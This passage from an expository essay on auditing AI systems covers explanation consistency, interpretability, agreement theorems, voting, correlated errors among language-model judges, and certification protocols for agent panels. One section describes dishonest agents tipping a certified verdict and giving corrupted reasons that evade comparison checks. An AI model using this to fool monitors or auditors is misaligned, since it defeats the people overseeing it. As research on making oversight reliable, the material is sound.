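The judge translates $a$ and $b$ into the same term and leaves the outputs unchanged. One local explanation covers $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and predicts endless 0s from $s_0$ and endless 1s from $s_1$ and $s_2$. The other covers $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and predicts endless 1s from all of them. The explanations are compatible because they make the same predictions for $s_1$ and $s_2$, where they overlap.

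An attempt to build a global explanation from them leads to a contradiction:

1. From $s_0$, input $a$ leads to $s_0$ and input $b$ leads to $s_2$. The explanation cannot distinguish the inputs, so it has one next state for both. As states just reached, $s_0$ and $s_2$ must therefore share a label, $p$.
2. The explanation has to predict endless 0s from $s_0$. After one step it is in $p$, so it must predict endless 0s from $p$.
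3. From $s_3$, input $a$ leads to $s_3$ and input $b$ leads to $s_2$. As a state just reached, $s_3$ must have the same label as $s_2$, which is $p$.
4. The explanation has to predict endless 1s from $s_3$, so it must also predict endless 1s from $p$.

The compatibility check misses this conflict because it compares only predictions that start in $s_1$ or $s_2$. The local explanation for $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ labels $s_2$ "endless 1s" when the machine starts there and "endless 0s" when it has just arrived from $s_0$. This makes the explanation wrong over more than one step. If the machine starts in $s_0$ and receives $b$ then $a$, it outputs 0 then 1, but the explanation predicts 0 then 0.

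If each state had to keep one label, no explanation would cover both $s_0$ and $s_2$, so the example would no longer show a failure of gluing. Wang's conference slides, *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems* (2026), warn that small changes to the definitions give different results. An auditor who tested the explanation on sequences of inputs would reject it before trying to combine it with another.

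Wang also considers a stricter definition of sameness, under which two explanations must share part of their internal structure. Compatible explanations then always glue, but the result may not be unique. For example, a machine that cycles through three states and one that cycles through six are behaviourally equivalent if both always output the same value, but the stricter definition treats them as different.

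### When simple rules always glue

The answer is clearer for *stateless* explanations, which are single rules from translated inputs to translated outputs. Suppose one auditor finds that a mail system always blocks confidential letters, and another finds that it always mails confidential spreadsheets. Both also test the same ordinary documents and find that the system mails them. The auditors agree about everything they have both tested, but no single rule can describe what the system does with "confidential" documents, because the judge uses that term for both the letters and the spreadsheets.

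Wang proves a general condition for inputs that vary continuously. The judge groups raw inputs into clusters, one for each translated input. A cluster splits persistently if the inputs in it and in all sufficiently similar clusters fall into two separated parts, and the cluster itself has inputs in both. Stateless explanations always glue if and only if no cluster splits persistently.

If only one cluster is broken, the local explanations still fit into one account. Suppose the raw inputs are the points of a square with its centre removed, and the judge keeps only the horizontal coordinate. The missing point cuts the middle vertical line in two. Every other vertical line is whole, so a continuous rule takes a single value on each of them, and by continuity the two halves of the middle line must have the same value. The theorem assumes that the set of inputs is closed and bounded, and the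 square without its centre isn't closed, but this argument doesn't need the theorem.

Wang adds that gluing is automatic when the outputs are separate labels, such as "blocked" and "mailed". The letters and spreadsheets are a counterexample, so the claim needs a further assumption, such as that the raw inputs form one connected piece. Documents are not connected in this way, because there is no continuous path from one text to another.

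Explanations that are only approximately right raise the same problem as the three tables. In another of Wang's examples, the judge translates three inputs into one term, so an explanation has to predict a single point for all three. The system's outputs for these inputs are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. The midpoint between any two corners is 1 from each, but the best point for all three is the centre, which is about 1.155 from each. If the permitted error is 1.1, any two local explanations can be reconciled, but all three cannot.

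The number of explanations an auditor must check together depends on the type of output. If the output consists of $d$ numbers, Helly's theorem from geometry shows that checking every group of $d+1$ explanations is enough. For a classifier that assigns probabilities to ten categories, this means groups of ten, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so only nine can vary freely. If the classifier names only one category, checking every pair is enough. These results apply to the largest error on any input, whereas researchers usually report average errors.

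### Measuring how badly reports fit

Real reports rarely match exactly, so an auditor also needs to know how far apart they are. Robinson (2020), in *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces*, defines a measure called the *consistency radius*. Each region has its own report. Whenever region $V$ contains region $U$, the auditor restricts the report $a(V)$ to $U$ and measures its distance from the report $a(U)$. The consistency radius is the largest of these distances:

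$$c(a) = \max_{U \subseteq V}\; d_U\big(a(V)|_U,\; a(U)\big)$$

Suppose four reports give the monthly share of documents that were confidential. They match in every month except March.

| Report | Period | Share for March |
|---|---|---|
| Company | January–May | 23% |
| First auditor | January–March | 20% |
| Second auditor | March–May | 26% |
| Separate count | March | 21% |

The radius is 5 percentage points, the gap between the second auditor's figure and the separate count. The two auditors' figures differ by 6 points, but neither period contains the other, so the definition includes no direct comparison between them. An auditor can calculate the radius for part of the period. It is 1 point for January to March and 5 points for March to May, which suggests that the second auditor's report is the one to examine.

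Robinson also shows that if restriction never multiplies a distance by more than $K$, every consistent set differs from at least one report by $c(a)/(1+K)$ or more. In this example, the distance between two reports is the largest gap in any month. Dropping months cannot increase it, so $K = 1$ and the bound is 2.5 points. The true figures are consistent with one another, so at least one report must be wrong by at least that much. The closest consistent set has 23% in all four reports, which changes each of the auditors' figures by 3 points.

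N'guessan and Kim (2026), in *SEAM*, keep every disagreement separate instead of reporting only the largest. Their method is for scientific models that each cover one region, such as part of a fluid or one season of the year. The explanation $s_i$ for region $i$ lists the predicted values, the assumed hidden physics and the sensor readings. For each overlap between regions $i$ and $j$, the method restricts both explanations to the overlap and subtracts one from the other:

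$$\omega_{ij} = \rho_j(s_j) - \rho_i(s_i)$$

An analyst can then see where two explanations disagree, and whether they differ about predictions, physics or sensors. The method also tests possible causes of the disagreement. If the analyst suspects a faulty sensor, for example, the method allows changes only to sensor readings, and it rejects the hypothesis if no such change removes the whole disagreement.

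N'guessan and Kim tried this in 19 experiments with physics simulations, statistical models and a small neural network, but no language models. In one, they fitted separate models of a household's electricity use to each season. Each model predicted held-out data from its own season almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.999. But at the points chosen to represent the change of season, the models typically disagreed by about 1 kilowatt. In a control experiment with identical models of a river's flow in every region, the disagreement was zero.

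They also introduced faults into a simulated fluid. When they shifted a sensor's readings, the correction to the sensors was 18.4 times smaller than the correction to the physics, measured by the sum of squared changes. When they altered the physics, the correction to the physics was 12.6 times smaller than the correction to the sensors. Both comparisons identified the right cause, but the repairs were approximate, whereas the strict test requires a repair to remove the whole disagreement.

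N'guessan and Kim trained a neural network with about 650,000 parameters on 1,000 simulated cases to predict how a fluid would move. They then tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar starting conditions, with 500 cases of each, and compared its predictions for overlapping periods of time. The size of the disagreement between these predictions had a correlation of 0.995 with the network's error. The usual method, which measures how much five separately trained networks differ, had a correlation of 0.71. The result is striking, but it comes from a single equation.

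### What a perfect fit leaves open

If two reports describe the same thing in the same terms and disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right. The consistency radius therefore puts a lower limit on the error but no upper limit. If all four reports on confidential documents were 10 points too low, the radius would still be 5 points, because subtracting one report from another cancels any error they share.

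N'guessan and Kim also note that their own measure shows whether models agree with each other, not whether they are correct. In their example, three rough models with an $R^2$ of only 0.85 agree exactly on every overlap because they have a common source, while three more accurate models, each trained separately, disagree. An auditor who chose the set whose models agreed better would therefore choose the less accurate one.

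A perfect fit also gives no information about anything that the reports leave out or that only one of them covers. Reports that never overlap cannot disagree, so their measured misfit is zero. In the electricity study, the researchers compared winter with spring, spring with summer and summer with autumn, but not autumn with winter, so the result would not have shown a jump between the autumn and winter models. The method also compares regions only in pairs, so it would find no disagreement between the three tables for A, B and C.

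Even complete comparisons miss some differences between explanations. N'guessan and Kim constructed two explanations that had the same predictions and sensor readings and agreed on every overlap, but assumed different hidden physics. Only a new kind of measurement could show which was right. N'guessan and Kim's method can list such possibilities in advance, so an analyst can see what the existing sensors cannot distinguish.

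### Descriptions of a network's components

Researchers often describe a layer of a neural network by a single list of *features*, patterns in its numerical activity that represent something, such as a topic. A description that is accurate when the network processes prose may be wrong when it processes computer code. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) proposes treating each context as a region with its own local description and measuring how well neighbouring descriptions match.

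The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. Javidnia recorded the activity of one layer for about 200,000 tokens of prose, web text and code, sorted the recordings into 128 contexts, and found the 32 main directions of variation in each. Javidnia then translated between neighbouring contexts in two ways, by fitting a translation to recordings near their boundary and by comparing the directions themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch between the two translations averaged 0.20 across 173 pairs of contexts, with a maximum of 0.37. However, another table in the paper gives about 0.70 for a single pair, and Javidnia doesn't explain how this can exceed the reported maximum.

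Javidnia also tests loops of contexts that return to their starting point. In the three tables, going from A to B and from B to C leaves "yes" unchanged, but going from C back to A turns it into "no", so the loop reverses the answer. Javidnia represents each mismatch as a rotation and multiplies the rotations around the loop. A score of 0 means they cancel out. The score averaged 0.55 over 84 loops. After Javidnia removed the least reliable links, the average fell to 0.46, but only 17 loops remained.

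These loop scores are hard to interpret. The paper gives 1 as the maximum, but by its formula a loop that reverses every direction scores 1.41. More seriously, each rotation uses the coordinates of the context where its link begins, so the product mixes coordinate systems. For example, rotations of 10° and −10° cancel, but reversing the sign of one axis in one context can turn the −10° into 10° and make the total 20°, even though the network hasn't changed. The pairwise scores do not have this problem.

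Javidnia reports that the measures also work on two other small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. But the 32 directions in each context come from a statistical procedure, and nobody has interpreted them. The experiment therefore tests whether coordinate systems match, which is only indirect evidence about whether verbal descriptions stay true. To test a description such as "active on confidential text", an auditor would have to check it separately on letters, tables and code.

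Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, address a different question: whether the descriptions of a network's components, taken together, explain what the whole network does. They distinguish a model's wiring, which determines how the components connect, from the function that each component computes. An explanation must describe the components in a way that agrees with their observed behaviour. It must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each component's function from its description. If $f$ is a component, $f$ its actual function, $I(f)$ its description and $R$ the method of reconstruction, then for every $f$

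$$d\big([[f]],\; R(I(f))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two functions and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. This excludes descriptions that are true but uninformative. In the redesigned mail system, where the sender blocks labelled drafts addressed to outsiders, "the writer turns documents into drafts" is a true description. But nobody could tell from it whether the writer keeps the label, so the descriptions of the three modules together would not show whether a confidential document can get out.

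Among explanations that meet this condition, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They also let researchers divide the network differently, as long as its behaviour stays the same, because its layers may not be the easiest units to understand. In their example, a network recognises animals and their colours using the same components for both tasks. An equivalent version has separate components for each task, which are much easier to describe.

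Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the reconstructions are exact, but if they are approximate, the errors can grow from one component to the next. Suppose ten components work in sequence, each doubles any error in its input, and each reconstruction adds an error of up to 0.001. The final error can then reach 1.023, about a thousand times the error permitted for one component.

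Approximate descriptions may also hold only for the inputs they were tested on. Gauderis and colleagues' method lets researchers measure accuracy on the inputs that matter for a task, but changing one component can change the next one's inputs. Each description therefore depends on an assumption about the other components, as in assume-guarantee reasoning, just as the sender's contract depended on the writer keeping the label.

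## What agreement among auditors shows

Auditors' verdicts, like explanations, can match because they are right or because they share an error. If auditors make the same mistakes, adding more auditors may achieve little. Even auditors who reason perfectly can agree without learning anything from each other.

### Why ideal auditors can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. Each calculates a new probability for some event, such as a breach. Aumann proved that if the two new probabilities are *common knowledge*, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can create common knowledge by telling each other their probabilities.

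To prove this, let $M$ be the smallest set of runs for which it is common knowledge between the auditors that the actual run is in the set. $M$ divides into groups of runs that look the same to auditor 1. If the probability of a breach is $x_1$ in every group, it is also $x_1$ in $M$ as a whole. By the same argument for auditor 2, the probability in $M$ is $x_2$, so $x_1 = x_2$.

Aumann gives an example in which two people, here two auditors, know each other's probabilities and still disagree. There are four equally likely runs. Auditor 1 can tell only whether the run is one of the first two or one of the last two, and auditor 2 can tell only whether it is run 4.

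| Run | Fault? | Auditor 1's estimate | Auditor 2's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

In run 1, each auditor can work out the other's estimate. But auditor 2 can't rule out run 3, where auditor 1 would not know whether auditor 2's estimate was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two such people will reach the same number if they keep announcing their estimates and revising them, provided that each has only finitely many possible observations. In run 1, the exchange goes as follows:

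1. Auditor 1 announces 1/2 and auditor 2 announces 1/3. Auditor 2 would have announced 1 in run 4, so both auditors can rule that run out. Neither estimate changes.
2. They announce the same numbers again. In run 3, auditor 1 would by now have identified the run and announced 0, so the repeated 1/2 rules out run 3.
3. Auditor 2 is left with runs 1 and 2 and revises the estimate to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that the two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before they agree. An outsider might think they were ignoring each other, although they learned something from every repetition.

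An estimate also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss a coin and initially consider every degree of bias equally likely. Someone who gets one head in one toss puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who gets three heads in four tosses. A listener who hears "2/3" can't tell which results led to it. The two people could avoid the problem by telling each other the results of their tosses.

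### Agreement that adds nothing

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis warn that two people may agree on a different probability from the one they would have reached by pooling their information. The two services that must load the same policy version are an extreme case. If each service has its own auditor, both auditors estimate the probability of a mismatch at one half in every run. They therefore agree immediately and learn nothing, although they could find out whether the versions match by telling each other which version their service loaded.

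In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet studied when it can be common knowledge that two estimates are equal. Their condition requires a set of runs in which it is common knowledge that the auditors can't tell whether the event occurred. The four runs of the two services form such a set.

According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, these cases are rare, and one exchange of estimates almost always gives the same result as pooling. Suppose the second service loads version 0 in 90% of runs. The first service's auditor now estimates the chance of a mismatch at 10% after seeing version 0 and at 90% after seeing version 1. The other auditor can work out from this estimate which version the first auditor saw, and so whether the run is safe. But this only works if the auditors report exact estimates. If the second service loads version 0 in 51% of runs, the first service's auditor should report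 49% or 51%, but an auditor who rounds to the nearest ten per cent will report 50% in both cases.

The theorem also assumes that both people start with the same probabilities and revise them without error. Aumann points out that people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. Even when the assumptions hold, agreement does not show that the estimate is accurate, because two people who start with the same mistaken probabilities will also agree.

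### Votes that contradict each other

When auditors don't agree, a company may put the question to a vote. Suppose three auditors of the mail system each answer three questions about the same run.

| | Was the document confidential? | Did it go to an outsider? | Was there a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Auditor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Auditor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

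The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each auditor's answers are consistent. List and Pettit proved more generally in 2002 that no voting method can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual answers, treats all voters alike, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

The company has to choose between voting on the facts and voting on the conclusion. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, stress that these are different procedures. Their system collects one overall verdict from each evaluator and then counts the votes. Suppose each auditor is right about each fact 80% of the time and all errors are independent. If there was a breach, a vote on the facts detects it 80% of the time and a vote on the conclusion 70%. But if a confidential document went to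 a colleague, a vote on the facts raises a false alarm 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a vote on the conclusion.

### How many independent auditors a panel is worth

The usual argument for a larger panel comes from Condorcet's 1785 work on juries. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the panel and approaches 100%.

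When most evaluators are wrong about a question, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. If 60% of all possible evaluators would accept a false claim, a single evaluator chosen at random has a 60% chance of accepting it, but a random panel of 101 has about a 98% chance of accepting it by majority vote. Lago and colleagues measure how reliably a panel reproduces the decision of the population it comes from, and they warn against treating that reliability as a measure of truth.

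Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel in a way that a simple formula can describe. Let each of $n$ auditors miss a fault with probability $m$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two auditors' misses. The share of auditors who miss the fault has a variance made up of $n$ individual variances of $m(1-m)$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\,m(1-m)$, all divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\,m(1-m)+n(n-1)\,r\,m(1-m)}{n^2}=\frac{m(1-m)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

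For $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent auditors, the variance would be $m(1-m)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of auditors:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/r$. If the correlation is 0.5, no panel is worth more than two independent auditors by this measure.

### Measurements of language-model judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges ($9/(1+8\times0.391)$).

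All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority answer was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best model did better than the majority.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But item difficulty explained less than 14% of the gap between the panel and independent judges with the same error rates.

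Kohli's panel included older models, such as GPT-4o. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also tested newer ones. The judges chose the better of two answers, and the table gives results for the same 400 pairs. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones available from the leading companies.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
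|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors more independent. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for frontier models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small one, which is why the mixed panel has a high effective number. On the 400 pairs in the table, the three frontier models had a more accurate majority than the mixed panel, because the small models in the mixed panel are much weaker. Hossain and colleagues write that the mixed panel had the most accurate majority, but this is true only of their other set, 300 pairs about safety.

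Wrong labels in the benchmark may account for some of the correlation between frontier models, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would have an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues tested this by altering some labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But the result they report is for the small models, which make so many errors that a few wrong labels have little effect.

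Other tests found similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best model was right on 90.5%, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

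Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much more often than others, so a company can look for judges that rarely do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. For four pairs of models on a set of science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

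Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation across the panel can fall even as majority votes become less reliable. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to choose a voting method. They applied this procedure to eight other datasets and ended up with simple majority voting each time.

### Faults that every auditor misses

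If the company investigates whenever any auditor raises an alarm, a fault escapes only when all of them miss it. For two auditors with miss rates $m_A$ and $m_B$, the probability of this is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + r\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

The last term is the covariance of the two misses. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the same relation for backup components. If their failures are positively correlated, they fail together at a higher rate than the product of their failure rates. If two auditors each miss 10% of faults, they both miss the same 1% when their misses are independent and the same 4.9% when the correlation is 0.44.

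With more than two auditors, it matters why the errors are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a common-cause model from reliability engineering. With probability $g$, something the auditors share causes all of them to miss the fault. This might be the language model they run on or the program that supplies their logs. Otherwise, each auditor misses the fault independently with probability $q$. Therefore

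$$m = g+(1-g)q \qquad\qquad \Pr(\text{all } k \text{ miss}) = g+(1-g)q^k$$

Adding auditors reduces the second term towards zero but leaves $g$ unchanged. In this model, the correlation between two auditors is $g(1-q)/m$.

To choose realistic values, Ghanem and Al-Bander started from Kohli's result that nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. With a miss rate of 10%, this gives $g = 4.6\%$ and $q = 5.6\%$. They also calculated results for a model with the same miss rate and correlation but no common cause, in which some faults are harder to detect than others.

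| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, common-cause model | All miss, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two models with correlated errors give the same results for one or two auditors and differ only for three or more. Measuring the correlation between pairs therefore can't show whether a large panel would eventually catch almost every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that 4.6% is the highest value of $g$ that fits the data, and that the true value could be zero. Finding out would require counting how often three or more auditors all miss the same fault.

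Majority votes have a similar problem. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.4. *SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, shows that some panels with these figures will have a wrong majority at least 4% of the time, however large they are. In such a panel, all the auditors rely on a single source 40% of the time, and that source is wrong 10% of the time. But a different panel could have the same miss rate and correlation if about 22% of faults were hard, each auditor missed 46% of the hard ones, and nobody missed the others. If this panel were very large, it would almost never have a wrong majority, because fewer than half of the auditors would miss even a hard fault.

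A fault shared by reviewers can make an otherwise very reliable panel fail. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates panels of three reviewers that fail if at least two reviewers fail. Without a shared fault, these panels failed on at most 1.3% of unsafe tasks. A shared fault in the reviewers' observations raised the rate to 99.6%, and a shared fault in their calculations to 82.2%.

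Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that one auditor that shares no components with the others can be worth more than any number of similar ones. In the common-cause model, two auditors that share nothing both miss the same fault 1% of the time, while similar auditors all miss it at least 4.6% of the time, however many there are. However, the model assumes that auditors with no shared components make independent errors, and an experiment by Knight and Leveson in the 1980s gives reason to doubt this. As Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise it, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, explained that this can happen without shared code because some inputs are hard for every version.

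Correlation has one benefit for an audit: it reduces the number of safe runs with a false alarm. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calculates the effect for two steps that each fail 5% of the time. With the correlation measured in the paper, both fail in 1.67% of runs instead of 0.25%, but at least one fails in 8.3% instead of 9.75%. The correlated pair therefore stops fewer safe runs if the failures are false alarms and any alarm stops a run, but it lets more faults through if the failures are missed faults.

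### Modules that test one another

Voting gives every auditor the same weight. If auditors can test one another, the results may show which of them to trust. Preparata, Metze and Chien published the standard model in 1967, for computers whose units test each other. Each test ends in a pass or a fail. A healthy tester always gives the right result, while a faulty one may give either. An analyst who knows that at most $t$ units are faulty tries to identify them from the results.

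Suppose five language models, A to E, test each other on tasks with known answers, and at most two are faulty.

| Tester | Results |
|---|---|
| A | B fails, C passes |
| B | C fails, D passes |
| C | D fails, E passes |
| D | E fails, A fails |
| E | A passes, B fails |

Every model has failed at least one test. Counting the results identifies only B as suspicious, because each of the others has one pass and one fail. But the analyst can find both faulty models by reasoning about who passed whom:

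1. Suppose A is faulty. E passed A, so E must be faulty too, since a healthy tester would have failed A. C passed E, so C must also be faulty. That makes three faulty models, which is more than the limit. Therefore A is healthy.
2. A's results are right, so B is faulty and C is healthy.
3. C's results are right, so D is faulty and E is healthy.

The method requires at least $2t+1$ modules. If two of four modules are faulty, A and B might pass each other and fail C and D, while C and D pass each other and fail A and B. Either pair could then be faulty. The same ambiguity can arise whenever the analyst can divide the modules into two groups of at most $t$ each.

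At least $t$ other modules must also test each module. If only $t-1$ modules test X, all of them may be faulty, and their results then can't show whether X is faulty. X's own results don't help either, because a faulty module can give the same results as a healthy one. Five modules with two possible faults therefore need at least ten tests, the number in the table. Hakimi and Amin proved in 1974 that these two conditions are sufficient if no two modules test each other.

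### When healthy testers make mistakes

A healthy language model may misjudge a test, so it is too strong to assume that healthy testers are always right. If only one result is wrong, the analyst may notice. Suppose A is healthy but fails C by mistake, and the other results stay the same. Then no set of one or two faulty models fits the results, so the analyst knows that an assumption is false but not which one. The same happens if A wrongly passes B.

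It is more dangerous when testers miss a fault for the same reason. Suppose A and E both overlook B's fault, perhaps because all three models have the same blind spot, and B now passes C and fails D. If at most two models are faulty, the only explanation that fits the results is that D alone is faulty. The analyst would clear B and see no sign of the mistake. If each tester misses a fault 10% of the time, both will miss B's fault in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in about 5% if the correlation is 0.44. Repeating the tests helps only if the testers' mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

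### Checking the points where agents diverge

Another approach is to examine the agents' reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor for cases in which several agents answer the same question:

1. It divides each agent's written reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that have nearly the same meaning, so that the agents' reasoning forms a tree. Agents who reason alike share a path, and the path splits where they diverge.
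3. At each split, a language model receives the steps before it and the next few steps on each branch, and chooses the branch with the better support.
4. The system follows the chosen branch to an answer. It can also keep several branches open and choose between their answers at the end.

Yang and colleagues also trained the language model on examples in which the more popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply follow the majority.

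AgentAuditor's accuracy was about 3.2 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks. The table separates questions where the majority was right from those where it was wrong but at least one agent had the correct answer. GSM8K and AMC are sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
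|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model judging the full reasoning | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

AgentAuditor also overturns some correct majorities, so whether it helps depends on how often the majority is wrong. At the GSM8K rates, it does better than voting if there is more than about one correctable wrong majority for every 24 correct ones. At the AMC rates, the threshold is about one for every ten.

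The method uses fewer tokens than judging the full reasoning, an average of 973 per question compared with 1,762, because the language model reads only the parts around each split. However, the agents were small models with three to eight billion parameters, and the benefit was smaller for stronger models. On GSM8K, the gain over voting was 3.3 to 4.1 points for the weakest model but only 0.4 to 0.7 for the strongest.

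Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover an answer that no agent has found. If all the agents make the same mistake, their reasoning may never diverge, which leaves nothing to check. AgentAuditor would therefore not help with the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, unless some of the judges gave different wrong answers and the final check solved the problem from scratch.

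In the vote on the mail system, the auditors disagree about the document's label and the recipient's status. Checking the records of both would show whether there was a breach, even if only one auditor had reported it. An AI system that summarises the auditors' arguments can't replace that check, because a well-argued claim about the label may still be false.

### What a certificate of agreement guarantees

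Some agents may try to manipulate the verdict. Computer scientists have long studied how $n$ agents can agree on a result when up to $f$ of them may behave arbitrarily. Agreement requires $n \ge 3f+1$ if there is no guarantee on how quickly messages arrive. Mutual testing needs only $2t+1$ modules, but it relies on a trusted analyst who receives all the results, whereas here the agents must agree among themselves.

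*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to language-model agents that judge claims. A verdict receives a certificate if $2f+1$ different agents sign it. Since at most $f$ signers are dishonest, at least $f+1$ are honest. The protocol can also certify a numerical summary of the agents' reasoning. Without enough agreement, it issues no verdict.

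Xu and colleagues distinguish four guarantees:

- Honest agents record the same outcome.
- Enough agents have signed it.
- The signers' reasoning is similar, according to a numerical measure.
- The verdict is the one that most honest agents support, or the most common one if none has a majority.

The first three can hold when the fourth doesn't, as one of their own test runs showed. Ten agents, two of them dishonest, had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim. Five honest agents found that it didn't, because it was insufficient, and three found that it did. The two dishonest agents voted with the three, producing a tie. The protocol's published rule broke ties in favour of "support", and five signatures were enough for a certificate. The certified verdict was wrong by both the honest agents' vote and the benchmark's label.

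The repair was to issue a certificate only when the leading verdict is ahead by at least one vote. This prevented the error and reduced the share of tasks with a certified verdict by at most two percentage points. But a one-vote lead doesn't guarantee that honest agents favoured the leading verdict. That guarantee requires a lead greater than $f$, which means at least three votes when two agents may be dishonest.

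Comparing the agents' reasoning did not let the protocol certify more verdicts. Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same guarantee about the verdict, requiring this comparison is stricter than a certified majority vote. In their tests, both methods certified the same tasks, which made up 72% of the total when dishonest agents voted without seeing the honest agents' votes and 64% when they could see those votes first.

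The comparison was also poor at detecting dishonest agents who voted for the right verdict but gave corrupted reasons. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest agents, comparing explanations with a language model that converts text to numbers detected at most 8% of these attacks. A simpler comparison of the words detected 38% to 80%. Honest agents often explained the same verdict in such different ways that the corrupted explanations did not stand out.

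Even a lead greater than $f$ only ensures that the verdict reflects the honest agents' votes. If most of them overlook the same fault, the protocol can certify a wrong verdict even when every signature is valid.

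## Auditing a system run by several organisations

Checking the records behind a verdict is harder when they belong to different companies. Suppose the office in the mail example runs only the reader, and rents the writer from a model developer and the sender from a mail service.

| Organisation | Module | Records it holds | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (the deployer) | reader | documents and their labels | where each draft went |
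| Model developer | writer | texts, drafts, its own instructions and filters | labels and recipients |
| Mail service (the tool provider) | sender | recipients and delivery times | labels |

Combining the office's and the mail service's records would still show whether a breach occurred, but each company may have reasons to keep its records private. Each can also change its own module without telling the others. For example, the developer could replace the model with a newer one.

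Neumann and Singh point out that publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would let outsiders study the model but not see the instructions, filters and services around it.

### How effects build up along the chain

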